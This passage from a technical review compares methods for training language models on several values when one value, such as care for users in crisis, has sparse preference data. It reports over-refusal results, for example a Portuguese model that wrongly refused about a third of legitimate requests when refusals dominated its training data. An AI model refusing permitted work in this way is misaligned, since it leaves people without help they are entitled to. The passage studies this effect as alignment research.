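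Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback was therefore probably a side effect of long, repetitive text. The new responses also differed in wording and content, so it's unclear whether they were better or just suited the reward model that scored them. Vári-Kakas and colleagues' equal-weight models improved slightly on most of the UltraFeedback criteria, which also suggests that these values are compatible. Tsoi and Dönmez suspect that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do. However, they used a different base model for each dataset and trained each policy only once, so the source of the ratings may not explain the difference.

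### Safety with 5% of the data

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a small share of safety data can be enough, in *Equilibrate RLHF*. They mixed different amounts of safety data into about 260,000 general examples and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They divided the safety prompts into three kinds: those that mention something dangerous without malicious intent, those that show malicious intent without naming anything dangerous, and those that do both. For example, to respond safely to a question about acetomorphine, a model has to know that this is heroin and not the painkiller acetaminophen.

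After some tuning, the team chose 10,000 prompts with dangerous content, 3,000 with malicious intent and 1,000 with both. These 14,000 examples made up about 5% of the training data. The table compares the result with standard DPO on 20,000 and 60,000 safety examples. The first three rows for each model give the percentage of safe responses, and the last gives the average score on tests of general ability.

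| Model and test | Before training | DPO, 20,000 | DPO, 60,000 | Chosen 14,000, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, BeaverTails | 95.4 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3, WildChat | 80.6 | 90.3 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3, Bal-Safe | 53.8 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3, general ability | 67.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2, BeaverTails | 93.0 | 95.3 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2, WildChat | 65.8 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
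| Qwen2, Bal-Safe | 54.5 | 69.9 | 76.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2, general ability | 79.5 | 79.3 | 71.0 | 80.4 |

The chosen examples clearly beat 60,000 ordinary ones on Bal-Safe, a set of 10,000 difficult prompts from the researchers' own search app. On the two public safety tests, DPO with 60,000 examples did better in three of four comparisons. But it also lowered both models' general ability by about eight points, while the smaller set caused no loss. For a developer who cares about both safety and general ability, using 5% of the data was better.

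Tan and colleagues also changed the loss, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. Their version ignores parts of a preferred response that human annotators rate below a baseline, and parts of a rejected response that they rate above it. Tan and colleagues report that this made models safer than standard DPO did with the same amount of safety data. Both models also gave safe responses to at least 93% of BeaverTails prompts before this training, so the new examples added to earlier safety training. A value that the model hasn't yet learned might need more examples.

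A further experiment suggests when a few examples are enough. The team held the number of malicious-intent prompts fixed at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of dangerous-content prompts from zero to 100,000. Safety improved quickly at first on both kinds of prompt. After that, adding dangerous-content prompts kept improving safety on dangerous content but did little for malicious intent. Going beyond 3,000 malicious-intent prompts also added little.

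Tan and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to recognise bad intentions from a few examples, but must already know which substances, slurs and so on are dangerous. When they let a trained model look up information and review its own responses, its safety score on dangerous content rose from 72.9% to 90.1%. By the same reasoning, a few hundred preference pairs might teach a model to admit uncertainty, but they couldn't teach it every dangerous drug interaction.

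Large safety datasets also contain a lot of repetition. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs from five datasets and kept most of the safety gains of training on all of them. Their method represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and favors pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. It uses the largest dataset as a reference and adds directions found only in the smaller ones, so the largest doesn't determine the whole selection. It needs no new labels or trial training runs. But all the data concerned safety, so the experiment didn't test competition between a value with sparse feedback and one with plenty. The method also has little to remove when a developer has only 500 pairs about users in crisis.

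### When safety data crowd out helpfulness

Adding too much data for one value can make the data for another sparse. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (October 2026) show this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used supervised examples to train the model to refuse harmful requests. The data always included 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests. Only the amount of general data varied, from 10% to 60% of the mixture.

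| Share of general data | Share of refusals | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 51% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 34% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

When refusals made up three quarters of the data, the model refused about a third of legitimate requests. Adding other examples largely fixed this and made the model only slightly less safe. But Menezes and colleagues trained one model per mixture and tested each on 16 harmful and 34 legitimate requests, so the rise in wrongful refusals when refusals went from 50% to 60% of the data amounts to two requests. The larger mixtures also involved more than twice as much training, which may have contributed to the improvement.

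The researchers had made a more targeted change while developing the model. One version still refused some requests it should have helped with, such as how to support a friend in crisis. They kept the share of general data at about 48% and raised the number of helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about crises. Wrongful refusals fell from 8 to 4 out of 34. In a larger test, a model trained this way refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. This supports the case for well-chosen feedback, because a small addition reduced a specific kind of failure.

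DPO worked less well for them. In one attempt, they trained the first version of the model on pairs of its own responses, with refusals preferred. Training accuracy reached almost 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and even complied with prompts from the training data. DPO's training accuracy measures only whether the margin favours the preferred response, and a model can still be far more likely to begin with "Sure" than with a refusal. Two other DPO attempts also failed, including one with a source of about 28,000 pairs. A model can fit a few training pairs without changing its behaviour, so developers need to check what it writes.

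### Choosing what to label next

If labels are expensive, developers can collect the ones that will change the policy most. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes OGC-DPO, a method that chooses both a pair of responses and the criterion for judging it. An annotator might judge one pair only on honesty and another only on helpfulness.

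For each criterion $k$, the method trains a small model to estimate $p_k$, the probability that an annotator would prefer the first response on that criterion. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the same preference. The expected DPO gradient from a new label is proportional to $q - p_k$, so a label should teach the policy little if the policy already agrees with the criterion. The score for each possible label is

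$$u_k = |q - p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1}\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the direction in which the pair would move the policy, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for criterion $k$ have covered. The square root is large for a new direction and small for a familiar one. Suppose $q$ is 0.80 for a pair, and the estimates are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.30 for honesty. If the direction is equally new for both, an honesty label scores ten times as high as a helpfulness label.

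In their November 2026 study, Vu and colleagues gave each method 1,800 labels over six rounds. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selected 300 labels, except in the first round, when the selection was random so that the estimators had data to learn from. The table gives the reward on the worst-scoring criterion for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Dataset | Number of criteria | Random labels | OGC-DPO |
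|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 5.43 | 6.74 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 76.50 | 76.99 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 52.98 | 53.03 |

The benefit was substantial on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and small elsewhere. With Llama-3.2-3B, the worst reward on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 3.79 with random selection to 7.66. With all three models, an existing method that chose pairs without considering the criteria did worse than random selection on this dataset.

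Removing pairs on which criteria conflict, as some researchers do, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A policy can't rank such a pair in line with both criteria, so it can usually still learn from at least one of the labels. For example, one response to a request for help with phishing was a bare refusal, while another refused but offered to help build a legitimate website. The second was much more helpful and only slightly less harmless, so discarding the pair would remove a useful example of how to refuse.

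OGC-DPO saves labels but needs more computation, because it requires an estimator for every criterion and a gradient for each of the 3,000 candidate pairs in a round. It also saves less annotation work if an annotator who has read two responses can judge them on several criteria with little extra effort. Vu and colleagues used reward models instead of annotators and scored the final policies with the same models, so the gain might be smaller with real annotators.

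The experiments did not test the method under real imbalance. Any pair could receive a label on any criterion, and the training step gave equal weight to every criterion with new labels. A rare value would also make the random first round less useful. With two criteria, each gets 150 labels in that round, and if one criterion matters on only 5% of prompts, seven or eight of its labels would be informative. The method also can't create prompts, so it helps most when the relevant responses exist but nobody has judged them.

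### Making use of incomplete labels

Different datasets often have labels for different criteria, so combining them leaves gaps. If developers fill in a missing honesty score with an average one, the model learns to treat the response as moderately honest even though nobody rated its honesty. Masking avoids this by leaving missing labels out of the loss.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, used masking to train a reward model on 569,000 samples. The data cover 19 attributes, but each sample has labels for only some of them. For each sample, let $m_k$ be 1 if attribute $k$ has a label and 0 if not, and let $e_k$ be the model's error on that attribute. The loss is

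$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, e_k^2}{\sum_k m_k}$$

Because the denominator gives every sample the same total weight, a sample's only label counts ten times as much as each label on a sample with ten. This favours attributes whose labels come from specialised datasets over those that annotators usually score alongside many others.

Masking takes almost no extra work, since developers only have to record which labels are missing. In DPO, computing a separate loss for each value has the same effect. But masking adds no information and doesn't equalise the attributes. If an attribute has a label on 1% of the samples, the other 99% still contribute nothing directly to learning it. Wang and colleagues used masking to combine datasets and evaluated the reward model on broad areas such as chat, mathematics and safety. Those evaluations don't show whether masking protects a rarely labelled attribute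 or how a policy trained with it would behave.

### Writing data for values that have none

When the relevant prompts don't exist, developers can generate them. Liu and colleagues did this for all 66 values, including the 17 with too few public pairs. For each value, a Qwen model generated 100 subject areas and realistic user requests within them. It then answered the requests following instructions to prioritize that value. After filtering, each value had 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

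This approach needs computing power but no annotators. It also needs only good responses, so it could in principle cover values about extreme risks, which the study left out because it lacked bad responses for them. For the 49 values that had both kinds of data, training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the remaining gap on average across the models and both training methods.

However, the same Qwen model wrote the training examples, wrote the test scenarios and judged the results, so some of the measured improvement may reflect that model's own habits. It was also instructed to favour the chosen value whenever anything else conflicted with it. That suits an experiment on one value at a time, but in a mixture of values, such examples could teach the policy to apply each value too rigidly. Every value had 5,000 examples, so the experiment didn't test whether the policy would still learn a value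 from a small synthetic set when trained on a large set for another value at the same time.

Another approach is to write prompts on which several values matter at once. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that some prompts leave no room for a response that does well on both helpfulness and safety. On prompts that tested only safety, more than 30% of a model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 didn't help. Their method, MORA, creates new preference pairs in four steps:

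1. Find prompts on which the model's responses score poorly on one value, such as helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a request that involves the neglected value, in several versions.
3. Sample many responses to each version, and keep versions that produce both safe and unsafe ones.
4. Choose the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and use those two as the preference pair.

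Huang and colleagues report that training on all the values together improved overall reward by an average of 4.6%. The method takes a lot of work, because every new pair requires several rewritten prompts and many responses, each scored on every value. The average gain also doesn't show what would happen to a value with very few pairs.

Combined prompts could still be useful for the crisis example. A developer might take a student's request for a revision timetable and add signs that the student has stopped eating, so that a good response has to provide the timetable and address the warning signs. Someone with clinical experience would need to check these prompts, or the policy would learn only about the kinds of crisis the language model happened to write about.

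## Training values separately and combining them afterwards

Choosing better examples has limited effect if joint training itself is the problem. On this view, a sparse value is neglected because it shares one set of parameters, or one reward, with values that have far more feedback. The remedy is to train on each value separately and combine the results. A model trained only on the 500 crisis pairs gets no updates from the other 9,500. The developer then chooses how much weight to give that model in the combination, regardless of what share of the data those pairs made up.

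### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combined models by averaging their parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from a single model and train one copy on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters with weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, and try several sets of weights on validation prompts.
3. Deploy the best average as a single model, which costs no more to run than one of the copies.

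This doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay much closer together, and for these Rame and colleagues expected every reward $R_k$ to satisfy

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of copy $i$. Suppose one copy scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Their equal average should then score at least 0.65 and 0.55. The condition, called linear mode connectivity, holds approximately in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and it held in the experiments.

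In one of these, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They trained one copy on each reward, then compared averages of the two copies with a series of models, each trained on a different weighted sum of the rewards. The area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for the jointly trained models. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging was about as good as joint training and needed only two training runs, instead of one for every weighting. But if sharing parameters had done much harm in joint training, the averages should have done clearly better. Both rewards also scored every summary, so neither had sparse feedback.

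Averaging preserves less of what each copy learned as the number of values grows. An equal average of four copies applies only a quarter of each copy's changes. If the changes for different values are unrelated, each value keeps roughly a quarter of its gain, at least for small changes. With the 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, each would keep less than 2%. A developer can give a sparse value a larger $\lambda$, but only by shrinking the others.

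### MAPES step by step

Kim and Lee published a more elaborate method, MAPES, in November 2026. It has four stages:

1. Assign each UltraFeedback pair to the value with the largest score gap.
2. Train a separate adapter for each value. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, and the original model stays frozen.
3. Merge the four adapters into one.
4. Train the merged adapter for one more epoch on the pairs for all four values.

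In the second stage, pairs that clearly separate one value from the rest count more. Let $g$ be the preferred response's lead on the assigned value, $\bar g$ the average lead, and $e$ the difference between $g$ and the mean lead on the other three values. The pair's DPO loss gets the weight

$$w = \frac{g}{\bar g}\,\big(1+\max(e,0)\big)$$

In the ibuprofen example, response B scores 4 points higher than the other response on truthfulness and 1 point lower on helpfulness. If the two responses tie on the other two values, this pair counts about 21 times as much as a pair whose preferred response scores 1 point higher on all four values.

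The merging stage keeps only the largest 20% of each adapter's changes. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes, discards those whose sign differs from the sum's, and averages the rest. For example, changes of +3, +1 and −2 add up to +2, so the −2 is discarded and the plain average of the other two is 2. MAPES uses a weighted average instead, giving up to twice as much weight to a change that also points in the direction that would most improve the value its adapter was trained on. If the +3 gets double weight and the +1 gets no extra weight, the result is 2.33.

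The last stage combines ordinary DPO with a penalty that keeps the merged model's predictions close to the four adapters' average prediction. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on five benchmarks covering instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.18 |
| DPO | 42.28 |
| MODPO | 42.65 |
| Equal average of the four adapters | 46.36 |
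| MAPES | 49.02 |
| MAPES with a single adapter for all values | 46.04 |
| MAPES with pairs assigned to values at random | 45.25 |
| MAPES with only DPO in the last stage | 46.39 |
| MAPES without the last stage | 35.70 |

Separate adapters account for less than half of MAPES's 6.7-point lead over DPO. The single-adapter version was already 3.8 points ahead of DPO, so separation added about 3. It added nothing on honesty, where both versions scored 72.13%. The largest difference was on a 59-question helpfulness test, where MAPES got seven more right. RA-DPO, which trains one shared model on data that include the value scores, reached 46.08, almost the same as the average of the separate adapters.

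Without the final joint training, the merged model was worse than the untuned one. It won 0.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, compared with 34.2% for the full method. A plain average of the adapters did not need this final stage, even though it had only three quarters of the training the other methods had. Much of MAPES's success therefore comes from the one stage in which the values share parameters again.

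Harmlessness had no pairs of its own, yet the average score on two harmlessness tests rose from 37.0 to 58.0. Nearly all of this gain came from a test with 58 questions. On the much larger HH-RLHF set, the score rose only from 41.2 to 43.6.

The extra stages add fairly little compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and Lee report 38.9 GPU-hours with MAPES and 33.9 with DPO, and the increase across four models was 15–19%. The data requirement is the larger burden, because the method needs a score for every response on every value.

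The comparison tests whether values interfere with one another when each has equal feedback, so none of these results shows what MAPES would do for a sparse value. The assignment stage produced 37,663 pairs, ranging from 14,169 for helpfulness to 5,749 for truthfulness. After setting some aside for validation, Kim and Lee cut every value to 5,457 pairs and trained all the methods on the same set, 21,828 in total.

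With unbalanced data, a value's share of the pairs could matter again in two of the stages. An adapter trained on 500 pairs would probably make smaller changes than one trained on 9,500, so the sum would usually take the sign of the larger change. The final joint training would also weight each value by its share, as pooled training does. A developer could correct for both effects, but Kim and Lee didn't need to because their data was balanced.

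### When separate models don't fit together

Averaging the adapters beat DPO in Kim and Lee's experiment, but two other studies found that it often did worse than training one model. One likely reason is the distance between the models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, derived a bound on the loss of an average of two models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2)\ \le\ \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,H\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

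Here $H$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. With equal weights, the last term is $H/8$ times the squared distance between the models, so doubling that distance can quadruple the harm from averaging them. Training on conflicting values tends to move models further apart. Averaging is therefore safest for compatible values, such as the four in UltraFeedback, which joint training also harms least.

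VC-Soup tries to keep the models close by removing pairs on which the values disagree. It uses reward models to compute the preferred response's lead $g_k$ on each of $n$ values, in standardised units, and scores the pair by

$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_k g_k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}}$$

For two values, leads of 2 and 2 give a score of 1, leads of 2 and 0 give 0.71, and leads of 2 and −1 give 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the first two pairs and drop the third. VC-Soup then trains one model per value on the remaining pairs and averages the models. Xu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-7B, using reward models to evaluate the results.

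| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of separate models | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| One model, weighted DPO losses | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 | 2.39 |

VC-Soup had the best average but was less harmless than the jointly trained model. Much of its advantage came from the filter. In a test with two values, DPO on all the helpfulness pairs lowered the harmlessness score from −0.52 to −2.56, while training on only the filtered pairs raised it to 0.12. Averaging the resulting model with a harmlessness model raised the score further, to 0.57. Much of the gain might therefore be available without separate models, but Xu and colleagues did not report results for one model trained on the filtered pairs for all the values.

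VC-Soup's filter is risky for a value with sparse feedback. It may discard a pair because the caring response to someone in crisis is less complete than the alternative, even though that pair is one of the few that teach the policy to put care first. Vu and colleagues found that removing conflicting pairs lowered average reward in all their experiments.

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one value at a time and kept the changes for each new value away from the directions that mattered for earlier ones. After training on the first value, they analysed the changes in each layer using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by their effect. They then restricted training on the next value to the low-ranked directions. To decide how many to use, they scaled these directions up to the average strength of the important ones and allowed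 as many as they could without shifting the reward on the first value too far.

Lin and colleagues also balanced the data, using about 10,000 examples per value. They trained Llama 3 on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. Their method gave harmless responses to 87.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 52.7% for ordinary DPO. The two methods hardly differed on helpfulness and truthfulness, so almost all of the benefit was in harmlessness, the value trained first. Averaged over the three values, their method scored 75.2, against 63.6 for DPO and 60.2 for an average of separate models. When they opened 26 directions instead of 12 to the second value, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%.

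A developer could exploit this by training on the sparse value first. They could then train later values on any number of pairs without overwriting it. But the method protects whatever the model learned in the first stage, which might include a good deal of memorised detail after many passes over 500 crisis pairs. Lin and colleagues did not test a small first dataset.

### Separate reward models

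The other place to separate preferences is in the reward. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues argued for this with a bound on how far a single reward model must be from the reward of a group with share $\eta$ of the feedback:

$$\text{distance} \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. The bound nearly doubles as a group's share falls from 50% to 5%, but rises only another 4% as the share falls to 1%.

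Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model $r_u$ to each group $u$. It does both at once, alternating between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting the models. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Group size doesn't matter here, but the groups' rewards must be comparable. Preference pairs determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward for one group would fit its labels equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. Applying the method to values therefore requires first putting honesty and helpfulness on a common scale.

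*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) isolates the effect of separate rewards in an experiment with 60 simulated raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise responses, a third detailed ones and a third technical, formal ones. The paper proposes Preference-Aware RLHF, which sorts the feedback into three clusters and trains a small logistic regression model on each.

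| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The single model predicted preferences slightly worse than a coin toss. Separate models raised accuracy for every group and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. We should expect these results when raters want incompatible things and the model has no information about who is rating. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, so more accurate clustering might have helped further.

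Gopinadh and colleagues call the second group the majority, but each group had 20 raters. The experiment therefore shows that averaging conflicting preferences can fail even without a large imbalance, but it provides little evidence about sparse feedback. The researchers also did not use the reward models to train a policy.

### Isolation or sharing

Separation removes interference, but it also removes whatever a sparse value could have learned from the others. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when its reward model had little data. Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, separates only part of the reward. Suppose a frozen language model turns each response into 768 features, and a reward model for group $u$ multiplies them by a list of coefficients $\theta_u$. A separate model must learn all 768 from the group's own feedback. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes

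$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ holds a few lists of coefficients that all groups share, and $w_u$ says how to mix them for group $u$. With two shared lists and mixing weights that sum to one, a group's own feedback has to determine only one number.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, whereas the bound for separate models shrinks with the square root of the number from each group. For a group with 500 of 10,000 comparisons, their bound would be about 4.5 times smaller. This seems too optimistic, because the same formula would give a small error even for a group with no comparisons, whose mixing weights could not be determined. The bound is more plausible for the error in the shared part.

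They tested both methods with minority shares from 1% to 20%. In the film-review task, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser extent, concise. In the mathematics task, both groups gave correct answers a 20% weight, but beyond that the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, questioning ones. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

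| Minority share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, partly shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the film-review task, sharing a model helped the minority whatever its share. In mathematics, it helped when the minority's share was 10% or less, and separate models did better from 15%. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the separate models' scores were erratic, even falling as the share rose from 1% to 5%. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because the majority in film reviews cared only about conciseness, which the minority also wanted, so the majority's feedback was useful to both. In mathematics, most of what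 the majority taught was the opposite of what the minority wanted.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one number for a sparse value, such as how much reward a warning deserves, from $n$ labels with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The correct number for the common value differs by $\delta$, and the sparse value has a share $q$ of the labels. A separate estimate is right on average but noisy, with a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. A pooled estimate has less noise but misses by $(1-q)\delta$ on average. The separate estimate has the smaller expected squared error when

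$$n \ >\ \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-q)\,\delta^2}$$

If the sparse value has 5% of the labels, training it separately works better above 105 sparse-value labels when the two values differ by a tenth of the noise, and above 947 when they differ by a thirtieth. With a share of 1%, these thresholds would be 101 and 909. Whether separate training works better therefore depends on how many labels the sparse value has and how much it differs from the common one, while its share makes almost no difference.

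Training values separately should therefore work better when two values often favour different responses and the sparse one has enough pairs to train on alone. The 500 crisis pairs might be enough for a model to learn that a warning matters more than a complete answer, because that preference differs greatly and consistently from ordinary helpfulness. Joint training should work better when the values mostly agree, as correctness and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2, or when the sparse value has only a few dozen pairs.

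Neither pooling nor separate training works well when the sparse value has few pairs and conflicts strongly with the common one. With 50 labels for the sparse value, a 5% share of the data, and a difference between the two values of a tenth of the noise in a single label, pooling has the smaller error, but its estimate lies 95% of the way from the sparse value's true number to the common value's. Training separately would remove that bias but introduce a larger random error. Partial sharing helps only if the values have something in common, so a developer in this position mainly needs more pairs about the sparse value.
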